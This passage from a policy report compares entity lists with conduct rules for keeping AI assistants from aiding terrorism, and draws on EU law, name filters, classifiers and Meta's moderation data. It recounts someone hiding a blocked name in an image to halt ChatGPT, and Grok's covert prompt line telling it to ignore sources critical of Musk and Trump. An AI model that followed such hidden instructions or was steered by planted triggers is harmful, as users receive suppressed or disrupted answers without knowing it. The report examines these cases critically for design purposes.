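- solicits people to take part in a terrorist group's activities;
- gives instruction in weapons, explosives, hazardous substances or other techniques for the purpose of a terrorist offence;
- threatens to commit such an offence.

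A separate EU directive from 2017 defines a terrorist group as a structured group of more than two people who act together to commit terrorist offences. A group can meet that definition before any government lists it. The directive counts funding as one way of taking part in a group's activities, so a post asking for donations can be terrorist content too.

The most important acts for an assistant's rule to cover are inciting, recruiting, funding, planning and instructing. The regulation does not list planning separately, although its preamble includes choosing targets among the techniques that people may teach. An assistant's rule should name planning because people rarely publish their plans but may well ask for help with them in private.

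The instruction clause applies only if the material's purpose is a terrorist offence. This condition excludes a great deal of ordinary material. Companies told GIFCT that bomb-making instructions are normal in some forums about hunting, military training and fireworks. The condition keeps the rule from covering a fireworks hobbyist, but somebody has to work out what the hobbyist intends.

The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012) offers a more detailed way to make such judgements. Experts convened by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it to help courts decide when advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred is serious enough to be a crime. It sets out six factors, some of which an assistant can apply more easily than others.

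| Factor | What a court considers | What an assistant can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | A good deal, if its information is current |
| Speaker | The person's standing with the audience | Little, since users can claim to be anyone |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | What the conversation reveals |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | Nearly everything, since it writes them |
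| Extent | How far the words travel, and whether the audience can act on them | Only what the user says about publication |
| Likelihood | Whether there is a reasonable probability of action against the target group | A rough estimate from the other factors |

*Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary, states that speech must satisfy all six parts to be a criminal offence. That bar is suitably high for sending someone to prison, but a refusal harms the user much less, so a company can act on weaker evidence. It would be absurd for an assistant to write a recruitment post for a murderous group just because the user seemed to have no followers. A reasonable standard for intent is whether a careful reader of the whole conversation would conclude that the user probably wants to help with violence.

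A rule can require a different likelihood of harm for different acts. In the EU definition, only the incitement clause makes danger a separate condition. An assistant's rule could likewise require danger for praise of violence but not for instructions, because a poem praising a nineteenth-century assassin is unlikely to lead to a killing, while working instructions for a bomb are dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

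The EU exempts material for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism, as well as polemical views in public debate. Officials and companies have to determine the material's "true purpose". A hosting service can look at who published a film and what else they publish, but an assistant often has only the user's word, which may be false. Exceptions for an assistant should therefore depend partly on what the answer could be used for. For example, an account of a bombing that leaves out how to make the bomb is safe to give even to someone pretending to be a historian.

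The regulation's preamble also contains a model for a hybrid rule. If a person or group on the EU's terrorist list produced the material, that is an "important factor" in the assessment, along with the wording, the context and the potential for harm. A judge or moderator can give weight to the listing and still decide the material is harmless.

### Who decides what the words mean

Legal theory helps to explain why conduct rules are harder to apply consistently. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic account of the choice between the two, defines a *rule* as a law whose content is fixed before people act, and a *standard* as one that leaves some of its content to whoever applies it later. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to write, because somebody has to work out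 the right limit in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will consider reasonable and the court has to decide each case. Kaplow concludes that rules are the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

In Kaplow's terms, a "conduct rule" can be either a rule or a standard. GIFCT's protocol for attack footage concerns conduct but leaves little to decide once someone has seen the footage, whereas a ban on supporting anyone "associated with" terrorism leaves almost everything to decide, even though it concerns entities. Still, a list of names is about as close to a pure rule as a policy can get, and most of the AI companies' published wording on terrorism is closer to a standard.

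An assistant changes Kaplow's calculation somewhat, because a model can apply a standard to millions of requests without a hearing for each one, so each decision takes few resources. Users still have to guess where the limits are. A company can reduce this guesswork by publishing worked examples of common requests, which gradually turns parts of the standard into rules.

The Rabat experts warned that broader definitions of incitement leave more room for arbitrary enforcement. They also found that in many countries serious incitement went unpunished while the authorities used vague laws to persecute minorities. Those laws had both poor recall and poor precision, so a vague rule is not necessarily a cautious one.

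Agencies can also apply a neutral definition unevenly without anyone deciding to. New Zealand law defines a terrorist act by what someone does and why, whatever their ideology. Yet until 2018 the country's agencies devoted their counter-terrorism resources almost exclusively to Islamist extremism. The Royal Commission called this inappropriate, because the agencies had no informed assessment of other threats and had never made a joint decision to continue without one. It also found that this imbalance was not why they missed the Christchurch gunman.

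Software can also hide discretion. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism and Microsoft announced a project to improve Microsoft's AI content detection with a collection of verified material from designated organisations. Such a detector may learn what those organisations' propaganda looks like and be worse at recognising a group that nobody has designated. The partners rightly planned to check for bias and missed content. But a company could publish a rule that names no groups and enforce it with software that has, in effect, learned a list. Users would find the detector's training examples much harder to challenge than a name on a published list.

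### Whether "terrorism" is always a political judgement

Some critics object that identifying terrorism requires deciding whose violence is legitimate. If so, a conduct rule only moves that political judgment from the list into the definition. Two of the national definitions GIFCT collected show that this is partly true and that the wording makes a large difference.

Canada's main definition of terrorism requires a political, religious or ideological purpose, an intention to intimidate the public or compel someone to act, and serious harm or danger. Protests and strikes that disrupt essential services do not count unless the organisers intend people to be hurt or endangered. Ghana's definition also requires a political or similar cause, but an act done for such a cause qualifies if it is "prejudicial to national security or public safety". A government could apply those words to a peaceful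 march that blocked a main road. Neither definition names a group, but Ghana's gives officials far more freedom to choose their targets.

An AI company can avoid much of the dispute by leaving out the word "terrorism". Anthropic does this in one clause, which forbids users to "facilitate or promote any act of violence" against people or property. The ban on facilitating violence works well, but the ban on promoting it is too broad, because an essay in favour of sending weapons to Ukraine literally promotes violence. Anthropic presumably does not mean to forbid that essay, so a person or the model has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable violence.

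The company could instead write its rule about deliberate violence against civilians. The laws of war forbid such violence by any side, however just its cause, so the company does not have to decide who deserves to win. It does have to establish what a group has done, and people will dispute both those facts and who counts as a civilian. The company must also say whether the rule covers national armies, which GIFCT's four tests exempt. Some political judgement remains, but the company makes most of it in public and before it knows which group will benefit.

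### One clause drafted three ways

Suppose a company has a list that includes Hezbollah, the PKK and the Nordic Resistance Movement, a Scandinavian neo-Nazi group, together with their leaders and fundraising bodies. It could write its clause in any of these ways:

- *Entity rule:* The assistant declines any request that concerns a listed organisation or person.
- *Conduct rule:* The assistant does not help anyone to incite, plan or give instruction in deliberate violence against civilians, or to recruit or raise money for a group that commits or is preparing such violence. It judges the user's purpose from the whole conversation. It may explain, report, translate, criticise or depict violence if the answer would not itself work as recruitment material, a payment route or instructions.
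- *Hybrid rule:* The conduct rule applies to everyone. If a request would bring a listed organisation members or money, the assistant presumes that the organisation commits such violence unless there is good evidence that it does not. A listed name alone is not a reason to decline.

The entity rule is deliberately strict, to show what a name can do without any judgement about the act.

| Request | Entity rule | Conduct rule | Hybrid rule |
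|---|---|---|---|
| A student's essay on the origins of Hezbollah | Decline | Answer | Answer |
| A translation of Abdullah Öcalan's 2013 ceasefire message to the PKK | Decline | Answer | Answer |
| A patient's post praising a hospital that Hezbollah runs | Decline | Answer | Answer |
| How to donate to a relief fund that the list identifies as a Hezbollah fundraiser | Decline | Probably answer | Decline and explain the listing |
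| A flyer for a weekend hike with the Nordic Resistance Movement | Decline | Depends on whether the assistant considers the group violent | Decline |
| A recruitment post for an unlisted militia that plans to attack migrants | Answer | Decline | Decline |
| When a mosque is busiest, from a user who has written about wanting to kill Muslims | Answer | Decline | Decline |
| A fundraising letter for an unlisted rebel unit in Myanmar | Answer | Depends on whether the unit attacks civilians | Same as the conduct rule |

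The entity rule is wrong about the first three requests. Refusing to translate Öcalan's message is especially perverse, because he was telling his followers to stop fighting. The hospital post is a closer case, since praise for good medical care may improve Hezbollah's reputation. But a grateful patient is not recruiting or raising money, and a rule against everything that makes a listed movement look better would repeat Meta's mistake with the Taliban's promise to reopen girls' schools. If the hospital's press office wanted fifty invented testimonials for a donation drive, the assistant would decline under the hybrid rule.

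The entity rule also allows the militia's recruitment post and the question about the mosque, as would a hybrid rule that required both a listed name and a harmful act. This is a strong reason to write the hybrid as a conduct rule with an added presumption. The mosque question shows how much the conduct rule depends on context, because a visitor who wants to avoid the crowds could ask it in the same words.

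The list is most useful for the donation and the hike. The relief fund has a harmless name, the user does not mention violence, and without the list the assistant may not know who controls the money. With the flyer, an assistant with only the conduct rule must rely on its training data to decide whether the Nordic Resistance Movement is violent. A published list at least lets people see and dispute the company's view.

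Whether money or new members cause harm depends on who receives them, so the group's identity is a large part of the evidence when a request involves funding or recruitment. Bomb instructions are about equally dangerous whoever gets them. A company could therefore use its list for recruitment and funding and ignore it for the other acts, so that the list would not affect historians, translators and patients.

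The hybrid rule still has the list's mistakes. If the company copied the US Treasury's entry for the Palestinian Relief and Development Fund, its assistant would start by presuming that a donor was paying for violence. The British regulator's decision to let the charity keep operating could count against that presumption, but only if the assistant knew about it. It would be safer for the company to check each fundraising body before adding it to the list.

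None of the three rules deals well with the letter for the rebels in Myanmar. Many armed units formed there to fight the military government that seized power in 2021, and that government calls them terrorists. The entity rule allows the letter only because the company chose not to adopt the government's list, and that choice was political. The conduct and hybrid rules depend on how this unit treats civilians, and the assistant may have no reliable information about that. The company could tell its assistant not to raise money for any armed force, including national armies. That rule would be easy to apply and would treat every side alike, but the assistant would have to turn away a volunteer raising money to buy bandages for Ukrainian soldiers.

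## Building the rule into an assistant

Engineers can apply a written clause at several points in an assistant. They can check the model's input or output with a word-matching filter or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). They can put the clause in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They can also train the model to follow the clause, or limit the sources the assistant retrieves.

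Developers can check text at more than one point. Microsoft's Foundry, a service for building on AI models, offers four: the user's message, the model's request to an outside tool such as a search engine, what the tool returns, and the final answer. A check on the user's message covers only what the user typed or pasted, while a name on a web page the user has never seen can trigger a check on what the tool returns.

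### Matching names

A text filter can match a name because a name is a string of characters, but it can't represent an act. A developer can add the word "recruit", but the filter will treat a recruiter and a historian of recruitment identically. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, part of the instructions for Amazon's cloud service, describes a filter that holds up to 10,000 items of at most three words each and requires an exact match. Microsoft's filter also accepts patterns that cover several spellings at once.

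Official lists are poorly suited to such filters. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Updating of specification of names of persons designated as terrorists* (2026) reproduces the UN's al-Qaida and Islamic State list as of 8 July. For al-Qaida's former leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, it gives 13 aliases that the UN considers "good quality", including "Dhawahri Ayman" and "Eddaouahiri Ayman", but neither the main entry nor any alias matches "Ayman al-Zawahiri", the usual spelling in English-language newspapers. An exact-match filter loaded with every full name in the entry would therefore miss most English articles about him. The list names Islamic State as "Al-Qaida in Iraq". The group's longer name, Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant, exceeds Amazon's three-word limit, and a developer who shortened it to "Islamic State" might block an essay on whether Pakistan is an Islamic state.

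Adding more aliases catches more people by mistake. The UN's "low quality" aliases for one Russian militant include "Muslim" and "Aziz", and al-Qaida's include "The Base". Leaving out low-quality aliases doesn't solve the problem, because the UN counts "David Mayer" as a good-quality alias of Akhmed Chataev, a Chechen commander in Islamic State.

Filters make further errors in other languages. In Arabic, al-Qaida's name is also an ordinary word for a base or a rule, so a filter could block a lesson on grammar rules. Arabic writers also attach short words such as "and" and "for" to the front of a name, so a filter that matches whole words can miss it.

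### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that whenever ChatGPT was about to write "David Mayer", it stopped, erased its partial answer and displayed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the failure to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the blocked names, so the block was in ChatGPT, not the models.

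Users found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who directs the Berkman Klein Center, wrote that ChatGPT failed on any "question for which my name is the answer" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). A user could therefore trigger the filter without typing a blocked name.

OpenAI first said ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer and that it had fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that ChatGPT still failed on other names after the fix. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about those names.

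Some of the other names were most likely blocked because ChatGPT had made false claims about those people. It had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed. It had also invented a sexual harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, who told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him about it. But the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error, so the company was not blocking everyone who complained.

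Some people suspected a link to Chataev because officials had once confused a theatre historian named David Mayer with him. No evidence shows that OpenAI's filter used a sanctions list. However, an output filter into which a company had copied the UN's aliases would produce the same failure even when working as designed.

A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page. If an assistant had a filter built from a terrorist list, anyone could keep it from reading a page by adding a listed name to that page.

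An earlier word list caused trouble in GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code. NYU's *Banned* describes how Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found a list of 1,170 words in Copilot. The list was meant to prevent offensive output, but it also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". GitHub had stored the words as hashes, so reading the list required guessing words and testing them. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users complained that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", both routine labels in a medical database. One user called the behaviour undocumented. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, now tells Foundry developers that its classifiers are enough for most moderation and offers custom blocklists as an addition.

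### Teaching a classifier the rule

Older classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Microsoft's classifiers sort text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each at one of four levels of severity. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older classifiers are never given the policy itself and infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. They therefore learn both acts and names as patterns in the examples. If most of the examples that mention Hezbollah are propaganda, a classifier may learn to treat the word as a sign of propaganda, although nobody wrote that rule.

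Amazon also lets developers describe a forbidden topic in up to 200 characters, with up to five sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* sensibly advises against using topics to catch names. It also tells developers not to write exceptions into the definition. That makes the tool a poor fit for a conduct rule on terrorism, which depends heavily on exceptions for reporting, research and fiction.

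Some newer classifiers read the policy each time they judge a piece of text. In October 2025, OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the boundary, and keeping it to 400 to 600 tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text), or roughly 300 to 450 English words. A conduct rule fits in that space, but a long entity list does not. At five tokens a name, the 4,000 entries on Meta's leaked list would take 20,000 tokens, twice the length at which OpenAI says the model can still give reasonable results. A company would have to store the list elsewhere and give the model only the entries relevant to each request.

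Suppose a student asks, "How did al-Qaeda raise money in the 1990s?", and the assistant's name filter contains "al-Qaeda". The filter finds the string and returns a fixed refusal before the question reaches the model. If the student writes "bin Laden's network" instead, the question reaches the model, which starts to answer. If the company also filters output, that filter blocks the answer as soon as it includes "al-Qaeda".

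The software sends a policy-reading classifier the student's question and a rule that forbids raising money for violent groups but permits explaining how they raised it. The classifier identifies the question as a request for an explanation and returns a verdict of no violation. The model then answers, and the company can run the answer through the classifier too, in case it includes a working way to donate. If the student had asked for a letter soliciting donations to al-Qaeda, the classifier could have returned a violation, the number of the fundraising clause and a one-sentence explanation, even if the student had described the group without naming it.

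OpenAI's sample policy on spam gives each item one label for what the text contains and another for what the user wants. A company could do the same for terrorism, so that a teacher who pastes in a recruitment notice and asks for a rebuttal is not treated as a recruiter.

These classifiers still make many mistakes. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3 percent on OpenAI's internal test, against 43.2 percent for GPT-5. The model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, so the score does not mean that it gets a single rule wrong more than half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. Reading a policy also takes more time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find text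 on a risky subject and sends only that text for closer reading. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still took up to 16 percent of all computing power.

### Instructions, training and sources

A system prompt can describe names and acts in ordinary language, and a single employee may be able to change it in minutes. In February 2025, Grok users found the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in its instructions. It was in the part of the prompt that handled search results, according to posts quoted by the Latin Times. This was formally a hybrid rule, since it required both a name and an accusation, but it protected the named people from criticism. Users would have seen no sign in the ordinary-looking answer that Grok had left sources out.

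Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, as Grok's maker was then called, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately let users see its prompts. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a way to keep it from appearing in answers by accident. If his account of the employee is true, xAI let one person rewrite the rule for every user without review.

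After another unauthorised change in May, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt. In July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok had a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. This named nobody, but it could affect far more answers than the instruction about Musk and Trump.

A company can also block an assistant from retrieving pages from a list of websites. This suits the EU's ban on Russian outlets, but the block applies regardless of what the user is doing, and it misses copies on other sites, as happened with Mistral's Vibe.

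Training puts the rule into the model itself. OpenAI says its main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly and reason about how they apply. This lets a model use the whole conversation to work out what a user is doing. But the trained model contains no list that an engineer can read or edit, so the company can find out how a name such as Hezbollah affects refusals only by testing many requests. The model may also keep treating a group as listed after a government has removed it from its list.

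### Comparing the options

| Method | Cost of updating | Ease of inspection | What a user can be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Low for each edit; high for keeping up with aliases | Easy for anyone who has the list | Which name matched, but nothing about what was wrong with the request |
| Classifier trained on examples | High: new labels and retraining | Hard: mostly by testing | A category, such as violence, and a severity |
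| Classifier that reads a policy | Low: edit the text | Easy to read the rule; testing shows how it works in practice | The clause and a short reason |
| System prompt | Low: edit the text | Easy if the company publishes it | The instruction, if the model reports it accurately |
| Training of the model | High: more training and testing | Hard: only by testing | The model's own account, which may be wrong |
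| Limits on sources | Low for each edit; high for tracking copies | Easy if the company publishes the list | Which sources the company excluded |

Keeping a copy of an official list up to date is a burden. The UN Security Council's sanctions committee announced 21 changes on a single day in August (*Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries*, 2026). Hong Kong had reissued the whole list in July, seven weeks after its previous notice. A company can load such changes into a filter the same day, but it cannot sensibly retrain a model each time.

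The policy-reading classifier offers the best explanation, but the reason it states may not be a reliable account of the decision. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes hallucinated chains of thought among the safety problems it covers. A company should therefore tell the user which clause it applied. The user can then compare the clause with the request and argue that it doesn't fit, whether or not the classifier's reasoning was sound.

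### Using a list without blocking

A filter can report a match without blocking the request. AWS lets developers set its word filter to only report matches, and Microsoft has a similar setting that annotates text without blocking it. Microsoft does not yet offer that setting for agents, so a developer building an agent there would have to look up names separately.

When a name matches one on the list, the most useful step is to give the model the entry as context. Suppose a user asks how to donate to a relief fund that the United States has listed as a front for Hamas. The software can detect the fund's name and add the entry to the prompt, including who listed the fund, when and why. The model can then decline to help with the payment and explain the listing. If the same user asks for a history of the fund, the model can use the entry as one source among others. Entries for people should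 include a birth date and nationality to help the model distinguish a listed person from someone else with the same name.

A company can also use a match to send a request for closer review by a slower classifier or a member of staff. This is safer than blocking, but people who share a listed name would have more of their conversations examined. The company can reduce this extra scrutiny by requiring a second reason for review, such as a request to move money. A man named Aziz who wants help with his CV would then be treated like anyone else.

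The assistant can also report the listing as a fact. The United Nations publishes a summary of its reasons for each entry on its al-Qaida and Islamic State list. According to the UN Security Council's *Akhmed Rajapovich Chataev* (2015), the Council listed Chataev in October 2015 for activities that included recruiting and supplying arms. According to the summary, he "directly commands 130 militants". Chataev died in Georgia in 2017, so an assistant that repeated this without the date would wrongly imply that he is still alive. Reporting the source matters even more when governments disagree. If a user asks whether Hezbollah is a terrorist organisation, the assistant can set out which authorities list the whole party, only its military wing or neither, without the company having to choose among them.

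## Measuring the errors of a platform list

A company that acts on name matches, whether it blocks requests or just examines them more closely, needs to know how often the matches mislead it. This can happen in three ways:

- *Wrong listing:* the name does not belong on the list, like the Iranian tractor manufacturer on Meta's.
- *Mistaken identity:* the name belongs on the list, but the company has matched it to someone or something else. Officials made this mistake when they confused a theatre historian called David Mayer with a Chechen commander.
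- *Harmless mention:* the company has the right entity, but the user is not helping it. The Indian newspaper that reported the Taliban's promise to reopen girls' schools is an example.

A company needs different data to measure each type of error. To measure wrong listings, it could draw a random sample of entries, have independent reviewers check the evidence against the listing criteria, and count the entries that fail. It should also count how many posts or chats each entry affects, because a mistaken entry for an obscure firm may never restrict anybody. To measure mistaken identity, it could sample matches and compare birth dates, nationalities and other details. To measure restrictions on harmless mentions, it could sample restricted items and have reviewers who know the language and dialect judge them without seeing the original decision. At least two people should judge each item so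 the company can measure how often they disagree.

Outsiders cannot do any of this for Meta because they have access to neither the list nor the removed posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions regular audits of accounts banned under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy but does not give the number of bans that were wrong.

### Matching a name to the wrong person

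The best-known case of mistaken identity began in February 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. The dealer ordered a report from the credit bureau TransUnion, and it carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on OFAC's sanctions list. A salesman told Ramirez that the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, although it could also have checked birth dates, which OFAC publishes for many of the people it lists.

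Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent similar notices of a possible match over seven months. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could seek damages for the careless matching, because TransUnion had sent only those people's reports to businesses. The majority held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from an alert that nobody outside the company had seen. TransUnion argued that its alerts were not literally false, because they only called people potential matches. The majority answered that labelling someone a potential terrorist does much the same kind of harm as a false accusation.

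The case did not establish how many alerts TransUnion issued in total, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 8,185 people. Matching by name alone often goes wrong because many innocent people share names with people on the list. If a list has 5,000 people on it and each shares a full name with 20 innocent people in the country, a company that checks the whole population will flag 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than 5 percent of its matches can be right.

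The Court drew this distinction to decide who could sue, but it is also useful for an assistant. A mistaken match that closes a user's account does the kind of damage that Ramirez suffered, while the user loses nothing if the match only adds a list entry to the model's prompt and the model detects that the birth date is wrong.

Places can also share names with listed groups. In May 2021, while Israeli police and Palestinian protesters clashed around the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. A Meta contractor's employee had been copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, a militant group named after the mosque. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed Meta's conduct during that month, traced the mistake to a lack of oversight and recommended that Meta's own staff approve additions to its blocklists. An audit of the Treasury's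 entries would not have found this error, because the entry for the militant group was correct.

### BSR's review of Arabic and Hebrew enforcement

Meta hired BSR after the Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. BSR studied only the crisis of May 2021, which included a war between Israel and Hamas, and published its findings in September 2022. It interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, examined internal data on enforcement in both languages, and read individual cases.

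BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and missed more harmful content in Hebrew. The likely causes were mostly practical. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the crisis. It may have sent Palestinian posts to Arabic speakers who did not know the dialect. Its Arabic classifiers were trained on moderators' earlier decisions, so they had probably learned the mistakes too. On the busiest days, Meta had up to ten times as many cases as usual.

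BSR found no evidence that anyone at Meta meant to favour one side, but it found what it called unintentional bias. Governments' terrorist lists concentrate on people and groups that identify as Muslim, so a policy built on those lists affects Palestinians more than Israelis. Hamas also governed Gaza, and Meta's policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. The penalties were severe, and a strike for a harmless post stayed on the account unless the user appealed.

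BSR did not publish error rates because it considered the data Meta had shared too unreliable for formal disclosure, and it told readers not to treat the review as an audit. It also had no figures on how often people broke the rules in each language, which makes the per-user comparison hard to interpret. Suppose moderators are wrong about one removal in ten in both languages. If they remove 1,000 posts per 100,000 Arabic-speaking users and 200 per 100,000 Hebrew-speaking users, the Arabic speakers will wrongly lose 100 posts and the Hebrew speakers 20. That would still be unfair to the Arabic speakers, but Meta would have to fix it by narrowing the rule rather than by training moderators better.

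The review is more informative about causes, because BSR saw internal records that no outside researcher has seen. In its final update, Meta (2025) reports that it has implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. The changes include a system, launched in November 2024, that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update contains no error rates from before or after the change.

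### The cases that Human Rights Watch collected

In October 2023, after the Hamas attacks on Israel and the start of Israel's bombardment of Gaza, Human Rights Watch asked social media users for evidence of censorship, whichever side they supported. It asked in English, Arabic and Hebrew and had received 1,285 reports by 28 November. Its researchers excluded reports that lacked evidence, had nothing to do with Israel or Palestine, or involved speech that could count as incitement. They kept 1,050 cases from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had restricted peaceful support for Palestine in 1,049 of these and removed support for Israel in one.

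That ratio depends on who chose to write in, and the users who follow Human Rights Watch or heard about its request may have been mostly pro-Palestinian. It therefore does not show that Meta was a thousand times more likely to censor one side. Human Rights Watch warns that the cases may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them either, because they leave out the removals that Meta got right. Human Rights Watch still calls the censorship "systemic and global". The cases came from more than 60 countries, which supports "global", but a sample of volunteers is weak evidence for "systemic".

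The collection is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes Meta makes. Human Rights Watch found six kinds of restriction, from deleted comments to disabled accounts, and at least 100 cases of each. Not every case arose under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, but Human Rights Watch attributes the restrictions partly to that policy and its reliance on American lists, and partly to automated moderation. Most of the content was in English, so the problems with Arabic dialects that BSR described cannot explain most of these cases. In more than 300 cases, users were unable to appeal, so statistics on appeals leave them out.

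### Removals, appeals and restorations

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, and Meta (2025) gives the corresponding figures for Instagram. Meta (2024) covers Facebook from April to September 2024, which allows a comparison with the period before the January 2025 overhaul. All the figures below are for the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy in the European Union, and the percentages are calculated from Meta's counts.

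| | Facebook, Apr–Sep 2024 | Facebook, Jan–Jun 2025 | Instagram, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 483,395 | 511,211 | 395,163 |
| Share removed automatically | 86% | 71% | 44% |
| Complaints about removals | 89,700 | 86,075 | 54,840 |
| Items restored after a complaint | 28,167 | 35,083 | 28,663 |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 31% | 41% | 52% |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.3% |

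The error rate can't be read straight from the table because it depends on how many of the unchallenged removals were mistakes. On Facebook in 2025, complaints amounted to 17 percent of removals. Meta's error rate was roughly 7 percent if all the unchallenged removals were right, and 41 percent if they were wrong as often as the challenged ones. The true rate is probably between the two, since people are more likely to complain when they think they have a good case, but some users with a good case never complain. Meta also cautions that some restored items had not been removed by mistake, and that it does not restore every item that was. Some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

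Users who complained about removals under Meta's violence and incitement policy, which is a conduct rule, won much less often than those who complained about removals under its list-based policy. They won 16 percent of the time on Facebook and 19 percent on Instagram. Automation does not explain the difference. On Instagram, software made a larger share of the removals for violence and incitement than of those under the list-based policy, yet Meta restored about 2.5 percent of the violence and incitement removals and 7.3 percent of the list-based ones. This is some evidence that Meta makes more mistakes when it enforces the list. However, Facebook users also won 55 percent of their complaints about removals for adult nudity, which involve no list, so lists are not the only source of mistakes. Across all platforms in the EU, companies overturned about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions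 that users contested in two years, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

None of these figures separates the three kinds of error. If Meta restores a post about the al-Aqsa Mosque and another that quotes Goebbels to criticise a politician, both count towards the same total, although the first was a case of mistaken identity and the second a harmless mention. Wrong listings may not appear in the figures at all, because a reviewer who checks a removal against the rules does not question the list itself.

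The figures also leave out most of the people BSR was concerned about. In its "shaheed" opinion, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a comparison across languages. Meta instead publishes a rough substitute, the share of automatic actions on Facebook content that it later reversed, for each of the EU's 24 official languages. The rates run from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, but they combine all of Meta's policies and exclude Arabic and Hebrew, which are not official EU languages.

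### What changed after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It loosened several rules and stopped using software to look for minor violations, but kept automated detection for serious ones, including terrorism. The list-based policy therefore changed less than the rules on hateful conduct.

On Facebook in the EU, the number of removals under the policy was similar before and after the announcement, but software made fewer of the removals and users won more of their complaints. This could mean that Meta made more mistakes, or that it became more willing to admit them. The categories also differ, because the 2024 figures add together separate counts for terrorist and hate organisations, while the 2025 report has one count for the whole policy, which may include criminal groups. The table therefore can't show whether enforcement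 of the list became more or less accurate.

Meta's own measure of accuracy has improved. At the time of the announcement, Meta thought one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. By August 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. It then began publishing its worldwide precision, which in the third quarter of 2025 was more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. However, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

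These percentages cover all of Meta's policies, so they are a weak measure of the list's accuracy. In the EU figures for early 2025, spam made up 46 percent of Facebook's removals and the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy about 2 percent. With that mix, if half the removals under the list-based policy were wrong, overall precision would fall by only about one percentage point.

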